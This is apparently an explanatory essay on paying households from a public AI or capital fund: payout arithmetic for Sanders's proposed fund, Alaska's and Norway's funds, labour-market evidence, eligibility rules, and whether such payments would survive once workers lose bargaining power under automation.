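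There is still a case for holding a somewhat larger proportion of AI shares than the market does. If AI profits rise when wages fall, those shares pay most when households most need the money. But this protection fails if competition between laboratories makes AI cheap. Companies could then replace workers while the laboratories earned little, and the gains would go to the companies that used AI, as profits, or to customers, as lower prices. A broad fund would share in those profits. If most of the gains went to customers, however, even a broad fund might earn little extra, and its members would depend on whether housing and food had also become cheaper.

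A fund that holds only listed companies would also miss the private ones. A large public fund has its clearest advantage over individual accounts here, because it can buy private stakes and pay experts to value them. In a country with no large AI companies, a fund would need to hold mostly foreign shares, since a broad index of the home market could consist largely of banks, shops and employers losing business to foreign machines.

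## Setting the payments to households

Households can rely on a public fund in place of wages only if they know roughly what it will pay next year and can live on that amount. The starting point is

payment per person = payout rate × value of the fund / number of people

The payout rate is the percentage of the fund's value that it pays out each year.

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders's bill would authorise Congress to pay out 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, according to Roll Call. On a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of the 342 million people in the United States. If only adults received it, each would get $1,300. American employers pay workers $15.9 trillion a year, so the payments would replace about 2 per cent of that.

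The fund might not be able to pay even this much at first. Roll Call reports that it could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. At the 0.5 per cent yield that Cameron gives for technology companies, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person.

The table shows how large a fund would have to be to pay more.

| Yearly payment per adult | Fund needed at 5% payout | At 4% | At 3% |
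|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $54 trillion | $67 trillion | $90 trillion |
| $50,000 | $270 trillion | $337 trillion | $450 trillion |

American households and nonprofits together own $195.9 trillion, so a fund would need between a quarter and a half of that to pay $10,000. No fund could pay $50,000 from today's wealth.

Automation could make the same shares worth more. Suppose the fund keeps its fraction of the companies, their profits rise in line with all capital income, and investors go on paying the same price for each dollar of profit. Then

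new value = $7 trillion × (new output / old output) × (new capital share / old capital share)

| Output compared with today | Capital share | Value of the fund | Payment per adult at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 40% | $7 trillion | $1,300 |
| 2 times | 40% | $14 trillion | $2,600 |
| 2 times | 80% | $28 trillion | $5,200 |
| 10 times | 80% | $140 trillion | $25,900 |
| 20 times | 80% | $280 trillion | $51,900 |

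With a capital share of 80 per cent, output would have to reach about 19 times its present level before the fund could pay $50,000. That would take 70 years at the growth rate of late 2026 and 16 years if the economy grew by 20 per cent a year. It could take longer, because the $7 trillion is a market price, which already reflects some of the profit growth that investors expect.

A fund that owned more of the economy would depend less on growth. A fund holding half of all household and nonprofit wealth would pay each adult about $18,000 a year at a 5 per cent payout. If output and the capital share both doubled, it would pay about $73,000.

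### Choosing the payout rate

A fund uses up its principal if it pays out more than its real return. With a real return of 4 per cent and a payout of 5 per cent, it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and after 30 years both the fund and its annual payments are 26 per cent smaller. A fund that paid out 3 per cent would grow by 1 per cent a year, but its payments would stay below those of the 5 per cent fund for about 25 years. A high payout rate therefore benefits present voters but leaves people who are now children with smaller payments later.

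A fund's return has to cover more than inflation to maintain each person's payment when the population grows. If the fund pays out its whole real return and the number of recipients rises by 1 per cent a year, each person's payment falls by a third in real terms over 40 years, even if no investment goes bad and nobody decides to cut payments.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a citizen dividend since 1982. Oil production on the state's North Slope brought in nearly $900 million in the 1970s, which legislators spent quickly. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 per cent of mineral royalties and similar revenue into a permanent fund. A later law raised this to 50 per cent for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

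Most of the fund's new money now comes from its investments. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026) reports that royalties added $535 million in the year to June 2026, while investments earned $10.1 billion. The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of that year, or about $124,000 per resident. That is six times as much per person as Sanders's fund would hold, but the 2026 payment was only $1,200.

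State law contains a formula for the dividend:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × net income over five years / number of eligible residents

Residents should receive half of 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years, which is slightly more than half of what it earns in an average year. With $22.5 billion of income over five years and 625,000 recipients, each would get $3,780.

The state has not followed this formula since 2015. In 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, which reduced each payment to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the law to send the fund's income to residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held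 that the amendment reserved certain revenue for the fund but made no such exception for the income paid out of it. Dividends therefore need a yearly appropriation like any other spending, and legislators may ignore the formula even though it is still law.

| Year | Payment | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $2,069 | Formula, after several good years |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula, with losses from the 2008–09 crash |
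| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2021 | $1,114 | State budget |
| 2022 | $3,284 | State budget, with high oil revenue |
| 2023 | $1,312 | State budget |
| 2025 | $1,000 | State budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | State budget, including $200 of energy relief |

The figures up to 2023 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and the governor had proposed about $3,900.

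The dividend now competes with public services for the same money. Each year the state may draw 5 per cent of the fund's five-year average value. The draw for the 2027 budget year is $4.0 billion, and such draws supply about two thirds of the state's general revenue. If the whole draw went to dividends, each recipient would get about $6,400, so a $1,000 dividend uses about 15 per cent of the draw.

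In April 2026 the Alaska House considered paying the full formula dividend of about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that three Republicans joined the majority to remove it. The final budget cut the payment from $1,500 to $1,200 and added up to $144 million for schools, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. A family of four received about $10,400 less than it would have under the formula.

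Alaska's constitution stops legislators from spending the fund's principal, but it protects only the dollar amount, not its buying power. The legislature is supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation. It appropriated nothing for this in the 2026 budget year, when the transfer would have been about $1.5 billion. The money stayed in an account within the fund that legislators can spend by a simple majority. If they skipped the transfer for ten years with inflation at 2.5 per cent, the principal would lose 22 per cent of its buying power.

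The 5 per cent draw also leaves little margin. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* gives the fund's target as inflation plus 5 per cent. The fund returned 6.27 per cent a year before inflation over the five years to July 2026, which was below the target because prices rose by much more than 1.3 per cent a year.

### Payments after a market crash

Averaging over several years softens a crash, but much depends on what the fund averages. Alaska's old formula averages income, which can be very large one year and negative the next. In 2010 the dividend fell by only $24, although the fund's director said the fund had just been through one of the five worst years ever in the stock market (Miller, 2010, *PFD Announced at $1,281 This Year*). But the losses stayed in the average, and by 2012 the dividend was 58 per cent below its 2008 level. It more than doubled in 2014,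 when the recession year 2009 dropped out of the calculation (Fox News, 2015).

Alaska's newer rule averages the fund's value, which changes less. Since the 2019 budget year, the total draw has never changed by more than 10 per cent from one year to the next. But the dividend legislators paid out of it nearly tripled in 2022 and fell by 60 per cent in 2023. In recent years, legislators' decisions have therefore caused much more of the variation in payments than the investments have.

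Another method, which some university endowments use, bases most of each payment on the previous one:

payment = 0.8 × last year's payment + 0.2 × payout rate × current value

The table compares three rules for a fund worth $100 that loses 40 per cent of its value and does not recover. For simplicity, it leaves out inflation and the effect of the payments on the fund.

| Years after the crash | 5% of current value | 5% of five-year average | Weighted rule |
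|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | $3.00 | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| 3 | $3.00 | $3.80 | $4.02 |
| 5 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.66 |

If prices recover within two years, averaging spares households most of the loss. If they don't, averaging gives people time to adjust but uses up the fund faster. In the first year, the fund pays out $4.60 of the $60 it has left, or 7.7 per cent.

Someone who also earns a wage can manage a cut of 8 per cent a year, but a household that lives entirely on the fund could lose its home. A reserve of cash and short-term bonds would help. Suppose it holds two years of payments, or $10 of the fund's $100. If the other $90 then loses 40 per cent, it can still support payments of $2.70 a year, and the reserve can cover the missing $2.30 for more than four years. If the reserve earns 1 per cent while the rest earns 4, the fund's overall return falls from 4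 to 3.7 per cent. That reduction is reasonable because people could not replace the lost income by working.

### Keeping up with prices and incomes

A payment can also become inadequate over time. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. The next table starts with a payment of $10,000, assuming that prices rise by 2 per cent a year and real income per person by 3 per cent.

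| What the payment follows | Buying power after 30 years | Compared with average income (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it stays at $10,000 | $5,500 | 23 |
| Prices | $10,000 | 41 |
| Average income | $24,300 | 100 |

Linking the payment to prices protects what people can buy, if the index follows the cost of housing, food and energy for poorer households. Linking it to average income also keeps recipients from falling behind as incomes rise, but the fund must grow fast enough to pay for it. If the law promises payments that rise by 3 per cent a year and the fund grows by 1 per cent, the share of the fund paid out each year roughly doubles in 35 years and the fund starts to shrink.

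Growiec and colleagues see an advantage in universal basic capital because income from shares rises with the capital stock without any indexing rule. They also expect owners who pay for a basic income to lobby for it to grow more slowly than their profits. But a fund of shares has to reinvest part of its return to keep pace with the economy, and it falls behind if companies pay for expansion by selling new shares to other people.

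A designer can combine these rules by guaranteeing a minimum linked to the cost of necessities and paying a supplement that rises and falls with the fund. If the fund could afford $20,000 per adult in an average year, the law might guarantee $15,000 and let the rest vary. The reserve would have to back the guarantee, and the government would have to cover any shortfall once the reserve ran out.

### Whether the dividend made Alaskans work less

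The best-known study of the dividend's effect on work is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Nearly everyone in Alaska receives the dividend, so the study could not compare recipients with non-recipients within the state. Instead, it compares Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states chosen to match Alaska's employment, industries, ages and education from 1977 to 1981. For the employment comparison, those states were Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

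The share of people with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, practically no difference. To see how often such gaps arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and years in which no dividend began. About 94 per cent of these produced a larger gap. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so the study rules out a collapse in employment but not the loss of about one job in twenty.

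The share of the population in part-time jobs rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent, and most of the increase seems to have been among married women. Employed people worked about 0.8 fewer hours a week, though that estimate is less reliable because the synthetic Alaska matched the real one less well for hours. Some people may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs, and others may have taken part-time jobs after not working.

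Jones and Marinescu think two effects on employment cancelled out. Evidence from lottery winners suggests the extra money alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Estimates from other research suggest this raised employment by about 1.0 percentage point. Jones and Marinescu did not test this explanation directly, though jobs that depend on local customers held up better than others.

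Alaska's experience is good evidence that a small dividend need not stop people from working, but weak evidence about life without wages. The average family received about $3,900 a year, so nearly everyone still needed a job. Employers also still needed workers. Under full automation, a restaurant with more customers might buy another machine instead of hiring a cook, and the extra hiring that offset the loss of work in Alaska would disappear. But output would no longer fall when people stopped working.

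The results are more useful for partial automation, when some essential jobs still need people. Even then, a payment of $50,000 per adult could have a much larger effect than Alaska's dividend. Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have generally found little reduction in work, but no country has made such an income permanent. People in a short experiment have good reason to keep their jobs because they know the money will stop. A designer could raise the payment in steps as machines take over tasks, and slow the increases if hospitals or power stations could not find staff.

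### Norway spends its fund on public services

Norway has saved far more oil money than Alaska but pays no citizen dividend. Its fund held almost 23 trillion kroner in October 2026, about 4 million kroner (more than $400,000) for each resident, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku* (2026). Vigsnæs (2026), in *Oljefondet veks i rekordfart*, invites readers to look up the value of "their" share on the website of the public broadcaster NRK, but they can't withdraw the money.

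The money goes into the national budget. The Norwegian government's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* put the planned transfer at 579.4 billion kroner, enough to cover 26.8 per cent of government spending. For 2027 the government has proposed 608.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about $11,000 per resident, spent on hospitals, schools, pensions and other public programs.

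A guideline limits this spending to the fund's expected real return, on average over good and bad years. Norway now puts that return at 3 per cent. The limit was 4 per cent in 2016 (The Nordic Page, *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway*, 2016). The limit depends on a forecast, and lowering that forecast from 4 to 3 per cent reduces what a fund of any given size can pay by a quarter. Norway's finance ministry also wants spending to stay clearly below 3 per cent in good times, so that the state can spend more in a crisis (Moja Norwegia).

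The caution is justified. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, mostly because the krone rose against other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026). That is more than the government plans to withdraw in all of 2027. Norway can absorb such swings partly because taxes, including taxes on wages, pay for most of its budget. A state without revenue from wage taxes would need a larger reserve or a lower payout rate.

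### Cash or services

Trammell and Ho describe Norway's approach as close to universal basic services, in which the state supplies what people need instead of giving them money. Full universal basic services would include food and housing, which Norway does not provide to everyone.

Services work best where needs differ greatly and nobody can predict them. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 need medical treatment costing $200,000 each, which comes to $2 million, or $2,000 for each of the 1,000. If the fund pays everyone $2,000 in cash, the 10 patients cannot afford treatment, but if it pays the same $2 million to the hospital, they all get treated. People could use the cash to buy insurance, but insurers would charge those who were already ill much more unless the law stopped them.

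Cash works better for food, clothes and most housing, because people know what they want and can switch to a cheaper seller. A state that provided everyone's home would also decide where people lived. Under Norway's method, a household without wages would depend on other benefits to pay its rent, even if public services were good.

When Alaska cuts its dividend to pay for schools, poor households also lose more than they would if the state taxed high incomes instead. The cut takes the same amount from every resident, including children. Losing $1,000 per person costs a family of four 10 per cent of its income if it has $40,000 a year and 1 per cent if it has $400,000. A family with children may recover some of the loss through better schools, but a poor pensioner may not.

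A proposal should state which services will remain free before it sets the cash payment. An income of $50,000 that also has to cover health insurance and school fees is worth much less than one that doesn't. For households without wages, it makes sense to secure health care and schooling first and then pay enough cash for a home, food and energy.

### Who receives the payment

In Alaska, adults and children receive the same amount. People must have lived in the state for a full year and must apply, with parents applying for their children. Refugees and foreigners with permanent residence qualify, but people imprisoned for a felony during that year do not. In 2024 the state paid about 624,000 people out of a population of 741,000. Some of the others were newcomers or otherwise ineligible, but about 75,000 residents never applied. Missing the payment matters little when it is a bonus, but if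 it is someone's only income, the state should enrol people automatically from tax, school and health records. It should also pay monthly, whereas Alaska pays once a year.

Children change the sums considerably. Sanders's fund could pay its $350 billion in any of these ways:

| Rule | Each adult | Each child | Couple with two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | $1,300 | $0 | $2,600 |
| Children get half | $1,140 | $570 | $3,430 |
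| Equal amounts | $1,020 | $1,020 | $4,090 |

Children need food and space but can share an adult's home, so half an adult's payment is a reasonable starting point. If adults received $50,000 and children $25,000, the fund would need about $306 trillion at a 5 per cent payout, compared with $270 trillion for adults alone. Some of a child's money could be saved until adulthood, but a family without wages would need most of it right away.

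Deciding when newcomers should qualify is harder. If they qualify on arrival, a generous payment may attract more people than the fund can support, but if they must wait many years, they could have neither wages nor a dividend in a fully automated economy. Alaska first planned to pay people according to how long they had lived there, and the US Supreme Court struck that plan down in 1982 because it violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A rule that pays the full amount after a one-year wait has survived. A national fund could use a similar wait and provide basic support in the meantime. It could instead require new arrivals to bring some capital, though that would exclude most refugees.

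Equal payments also leave people with extra needs worse off. Suppose one adult in ten has a disability that costs $20,000 a year, and the fund can afford an average of $50,000 per adult. If it pays everyone $50,000, those with the disability have $30,000 left for everything else. It could instead pay everyone $48,000 and add $20,000 for those with the disability.

Alaska's 2026 budget includes both universal and targeted help with energy costs. Every dividend recipient gets $200 of energy relief, at a total cost of roughly $125 million, while a heating programme for poorer households receives $11 million. The flat payment is easy to administer and reaches people who would never apply for help, but it gives the same sum to someone with cheap gas heating as to someone in a remote village who burns expensive oil. A fund that replaces wages could set aside part of its payout for households with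 high energy costs and divide the rest equally.

### Paying people who lose work first

A universal payment from a young fund would be small. Sanders's fund could pay $1,000 to every American, or $35,000 to each of 10 million people who had lost their jobs. The larger payment would come close to replacing a wage, but it would drop to $3,500 if 100 million people were out of work.

To target payments, the fund would have to identify the right people. A worker may lose a job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager, and often nobody can tell which. A graduate who is never hired has not lost a job. Paying anyone with low earnings, and reducing the payment gradually as earnings rise, would be fairer. If the full payment were $35,000 and recipients lost 50 cents of it for each dollar they earned, someone with a $20,000 job would receive a payment of $25,000. But this would include tens of millions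 of people who have always had low pay, and the fund could not afford it at first.

A fund that acquires its shares gradually would have even less to pay out. Suppose the companies in Sanders's bill, together worth about $14 trillion, issued the fund new shares equal to 2 per cent of their existing stock each year instead of handing over half at once. At a 5 per cent payout, the fund could pay 10 million displaced workers only about $1,400 each after the first year and $6,600 each after the fifth. To give each of them $35,000 a year from the start, the government would need another $1.5 trillion over those five years.

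Delaying payments would make the fund larger but would not help workers who lose their jobs early. If Sanders's fund earned a real return of 10 per cent during rapid automation, after ten years it would reach about $18 trillion if it paid nothing out, or about $11 trillion if it paid out 5 per cent each year. People who kept their jobs for all ten years would prefer to wait, but people who lost theirs in the second year would need the income well before then.

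Money that does not depend on the fund's size can fill the gap. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Larsen and others (2026) for governments to limit the production of robots and AI computing power, sell permits to build them, and share the revenue as a citizen dividend. Companies would pay for the permits before the machines earned anything, so the money would arrive before profits did. But the permits would slow automation, and companies could build elsewhere unless other countries joined.

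Taxes and borrowing could support displaced workers while the fund reinvests most of its return. The law could set the point at which the fund takes over, for example when it can pay every adult $10,000 a year at its normal payout rate. In the United States, the fund would need $54 trillion at a 5 per cent payout rate, or $90 trillion at Norway's 3 per cent. Until the fund reaches that point, replacing wages would depend on taxes and borrowing.

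## Protecting the payments once workers have no bargaining power

A legislature that votes to pay every adult $50,000 a year can later vote to stop. Workers today could respond to such a vote by striking, but if machines did all the work, a strike would not disrupt production. The payments would then depend on elections, courts and property rights, and on whether owners and governments respected them.

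### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, makes the fullest case that the payments would not last. It starts with two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can help or harm whoever holds power by voting or threatening to revolt. The schools, roads and courts that governments provide to raise tax revenue also make it easier for people to press for more.

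Once AI does the work, income comes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and teaching a child to read does not increase it. Drago and Laine argue that nobody with money would gain by funding the school, though parents may still want human teachers. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might also fall behind countries that let their companies reinvest the money. People without wages would have little to bargain with and would depend on charity.

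Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken governments' interest in their people more than oil has. Oil states still need some people to run the wells, the army and the ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out. AI could replace the soldiers and officials too, and because it does not run out, it would not give governments the same reason to develop other industries.

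Drago and Laine accept that institutions can resist such incentives, but think incentives shape societies in the long run. One of their examples is the metal used in weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have weapons made of it, and this elite, fighting from chariots, dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies. As infantry replaced chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell.

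It is doubtful that citizens lose their power over a government once it stops needing their money. The government may still need their votes, and a party that needs 51 votes out of 100 has a reason to pay those 51 people even if none of them earns anything. In a democracy, the curse takes hold only if votes stop deciding who governs. That could happen more easily if a government no longer needed thousands of soldiers and officials to obey its orders, so automating armies and ministries may matter more here than automating offices.

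### What oil states show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxes on its people. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth more than $24 trillion and where an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weaker than it looks, because nobody has mined those minerals yet and the country has been through long wars.

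Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Resource income alone therefore does not determine how a government treats people it does not need.

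In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used public services to win people over. Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on oil-rich and oil-poor states around the world, partly using a version of the synthetic comparison that Jones and Marinescu used for Alaska. They conclude that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they face a threat from movements that want to overthrow the whole system.

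Drago and Laine object that a ruler who gives way under threat can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat. The second objection is serious. Oman's history counts against the first, because child mortality kept falling for more than thirty years after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. But the ruler may have feared another revolt, so Oman's history doesn't show that benefits would survive once revolt became impossible.

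Gulf citizens also have no way to vote out a ruler who cuts their benefits. Gulf governments have recently reduced subsidies and introduced new taxes. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) describes experiments in which Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, and their choices showed a clear ranking of what they most wanted to keep. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar, but citizens receive most of the benefits. Being useful to production is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a share of the oil money, and citizenship matters a great deal.

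Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the Congolese government gets about a third from mining. The two countries have fared so differently that this percentage is a poor warning sign on its own, though Drago and Laine suggest watching for when other countries' revenues look like these. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials and an active press long before it found oil. For this reason, the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

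Norway is therefore good evidence for building the institutions before the money arrives, but weak evidence about full automation, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes on their wages and can strike.

Researchers also disagree about how general the pattern is. Many find that oil helps dictatorships last longer, while others find no such effect after accounting for each country's history. Some find the effect only since about 1980, after governments took over oil revenue that foreign companies used to collect. If they are right, a reform that sends all the profits from AI to the government could create a rentier state. Universal basic capital avoids part of this danger because dividends go straight to citizens.

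In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) find that sharing out a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, while sharing out a small part can trigger it. A token dividend may therefore do little to keep the peace. They also find that payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

### Did workers' economic power bring democracy?

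Payments to citizens would be safer if democracy did not depend on their work. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Their model explains why elites did this instead of paying people not to revolt.

Imagine a household that has an income of 20 a year, which taxes on the rich could raise to 50. A successful revolution would give it 40 a year, because fighting destroys part of the economy. Revolution is possible only in some years, and the rulers pay only in those years. If q is the chance that revolution is possible in any later year, and people value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, the rulers' promise is worth as much as a steady income of

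50 − 0.95 × (1 − q) × 30

If q is 10 per cent, the promise is worth about 24, so the household prefers revolution. The vote is worth 50, because it lets a poor majority set the taxes every year. If q is 80 per cent, the promise is worth about 44, and the rulers can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, introduced a welfare state early.

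In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people have power because they can revolt, not because they work. They would keep that power if they lost their jobs, but not if an automated police force could defeat any uprising. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, on the grounds that excluding people becomes difficult once parties exist. Because of this assumption, the model explains how people won the vote but cannot show that they would keep it.

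The historical evidence fits the theory without proving it. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 in 1901. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, but that period includes a world war, so the increase is weak evidence of why inequality had fallen by 1901. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all reformed after revolutions broke out in neighbouring countries in 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed.

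*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) uses later work by Acemoglu and Robinson to connect democracy with industry. Landowners had much to fear from poor voters, who could vote to divide up their estates. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner gains from schools that train workers, so elites had less to lose from democracy as industry grew. Industry also brought people together in cities and armies, where they could organise, which made it riskier for elites to refuse democracy.

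Automation would reverse most of this. Owners would gain nothing from educated workers, machines could put down protests, and people living on welfare payments might demand far more redistribution. Garfinkel also notes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy has been common for only two hundred. He estimated about an 80 per cent chance that a substantially smaller share of humanity will live in democracies in a thousand years, if people and states still exist. A commenter replied that other trends have lasted much longer, and that an estimate closer to 50 per cent would be wiser until someone had counted them.

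Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) provide more direct evidence in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*. They recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement against a government from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers and rarely followed those dominated by peasants. In the journal version, they report that the result for industrial workers holds up well against other explanations, while the evidence for the middle class is mixed.

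Peasants fed their countries but had little bargaining power, so being necessary was not enough. Industrial workers also had unions, parties and international networks through which they could act together. People without jobs could keep or build such organisations, but they would have to do so without a workplace where they met every day.

The need for workers can even be a reason to oppress them. Samuels and Thomson argue in *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* that landowners supported dictatorships partly to keep farm workers cheap and obedient. Landowners had less reason to oppose democracy where tractors replaced workers, and they find that countries with more mechanised farming were more likely to become and remain democratic. But many people who left the farms could find work elsewhere. Under full automation, owners would have no workers to control but could still fear high taxes.

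Boix writes in *AI and democracy* that industrialisation helped democracy emerge partly by raising living standards, which automation could raise further. So the usefulness of workers was probably one of several supports for democracy, and nobody knows how well the others would hold without it.

### People who already live without working

Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose work employers do not want. Trammell and Ho note that essentially every developed country maintains pensions, disability benefits and support for the destitute. They explain this partly by cooperation among the rich. If one rich person evades taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that punish the evader, and each keeps paying because refusing would bring the same punishment.

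This is good evidence that people don't have to be productive themselves to receive support, but weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody is productive. Pensioners used to work, most workers expect to become pensioners, and families would have to support their parents if the state stopped paying pensions. Workers also pay much of the cost. Under full automation, the payments would be much larger and the owners of capital would pay for nearly all of them, so the owners would have more to gain by ending them.

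But the people who received the payments would also be a large majority. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier "as long as democracy lasts", because governments would no longer have to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than high wages. Garfinkel starts from nearly the same facts but reaches a gloomier conclusion, because the easier redistribution becomes for voters, the more owners stand to lose from democracy. The two arguments are compatible, and which matters more depends on whether owners could escape the voters' decisions, and so on who controls the police and the army.

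A majority of a fund's members could also harm the minority. If a fund pays 100 people $50,000 each and 60 of them vote to exclude the other 40, their own payments rise to about $83,000. They might exclude recent immigrants, prisoners or a region that votes for another party. A rule that everyone receives the same amount would guard against this if changing it took more than a simple majority, and so would giving each person shares in their own name.

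### Whether ownership would protect people better

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people who own shares would be no safer than people who live on benefits. He points to the aristocrats who, before the Industrial Revolution, controlled the government and owned most of the land, which was then most of the capital. They were in an ideal position to buy the new factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant, even in countries that had no political revolution.

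Millidge gives several reasons. The most productive capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms that landowners did not own. Many of those firms funded their growth from their own profits and did not need aristocrats' money. Landowners also could not tell how much a site was worth to a manufacturer, so they charged too little for it. An investor in a broad index fund today also owns little of the newest firms, because the fund holds established companies and few start-ups.

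Even a small leak to newcomers matters in the long run. If total capital grows at a rate g, and the original owners lose a fraction l of the gains on their capital to newcomers who lose nothing themselves, the original owners' share changes each year by a factor of

[1 + g(1 − l)] / (1 + g)

| Part of owners' gains that goes to newcomers | Years until owners hold half, at 10% growth | At 100% growth |
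|---|---|---|
| 1% | 762 | 138 |
| 20% | 38 | 7 |
| 50% | 15 | 2.4 |

Millidge thinks that established owners usually capture less than half of new value, which would put them in the last row or below it. Their wealth can still grow while their share falls. With 10 per cent growth and a 50 per cent leak, the original owners get 5 per cent richer each year. Millidge expects people's living standards to rise even as their share of the economy shrinks. For a household that needs an income, the danger is that newcomers bid up the price of land and energy faster than its own wealth grows.

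Readers discussing the essay on the forum LessWrong disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that kept their property, and listed the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty among those that lost theirs. Both observations fit the view that ownership can support a family for generations but gives little protection against revolution or conquest. Aristocrats were also few and often resented, whereas if most citizens owned capital, an attack on property would threaten most voters.

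Legal title gives people rights that a benefit does not. Shareholders can vote, collect dividends and sue if somebody takes their shares, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes private property. Americans who rely on benefits have much weaker claims. The US Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right in future Social Security payments, so Congress can change them. Alaskans' claim to their dividend proved similarly weak when their governor cut it.

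Legal ownership can still fail to protect people's payments. In 2008 Argentina's legislature moved more than $20 billion from individual pension accounts into the state system, although the savers had regarded the accounts as their own. Strong property rights also create a dilemma for reformers, because the courts that would protect citizens' new shares might first stop the government from taking those shares from their present owners.

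### Who could override each safeguard

| Safeguard | Protects against | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional clause | An ordinary vote to end the payments | A large majority, or a government that ignores the courts |
| Voting shares | Managers and other shareholders | Lawmakers, or managers whose decisions shareholders cannot follow |
| Independent trustees | Politicians who want to spend the fund | Lawmakers who rewrite the trustees' powers, or dishonest trustees |
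| Holdings in several countries | Seizure by any one foreign government | Each host government, for the part it can reach |
| Equipment that citizens can switch off | Owners and governments that break the law | Anyone who can bypass the switches or replace the equipment |

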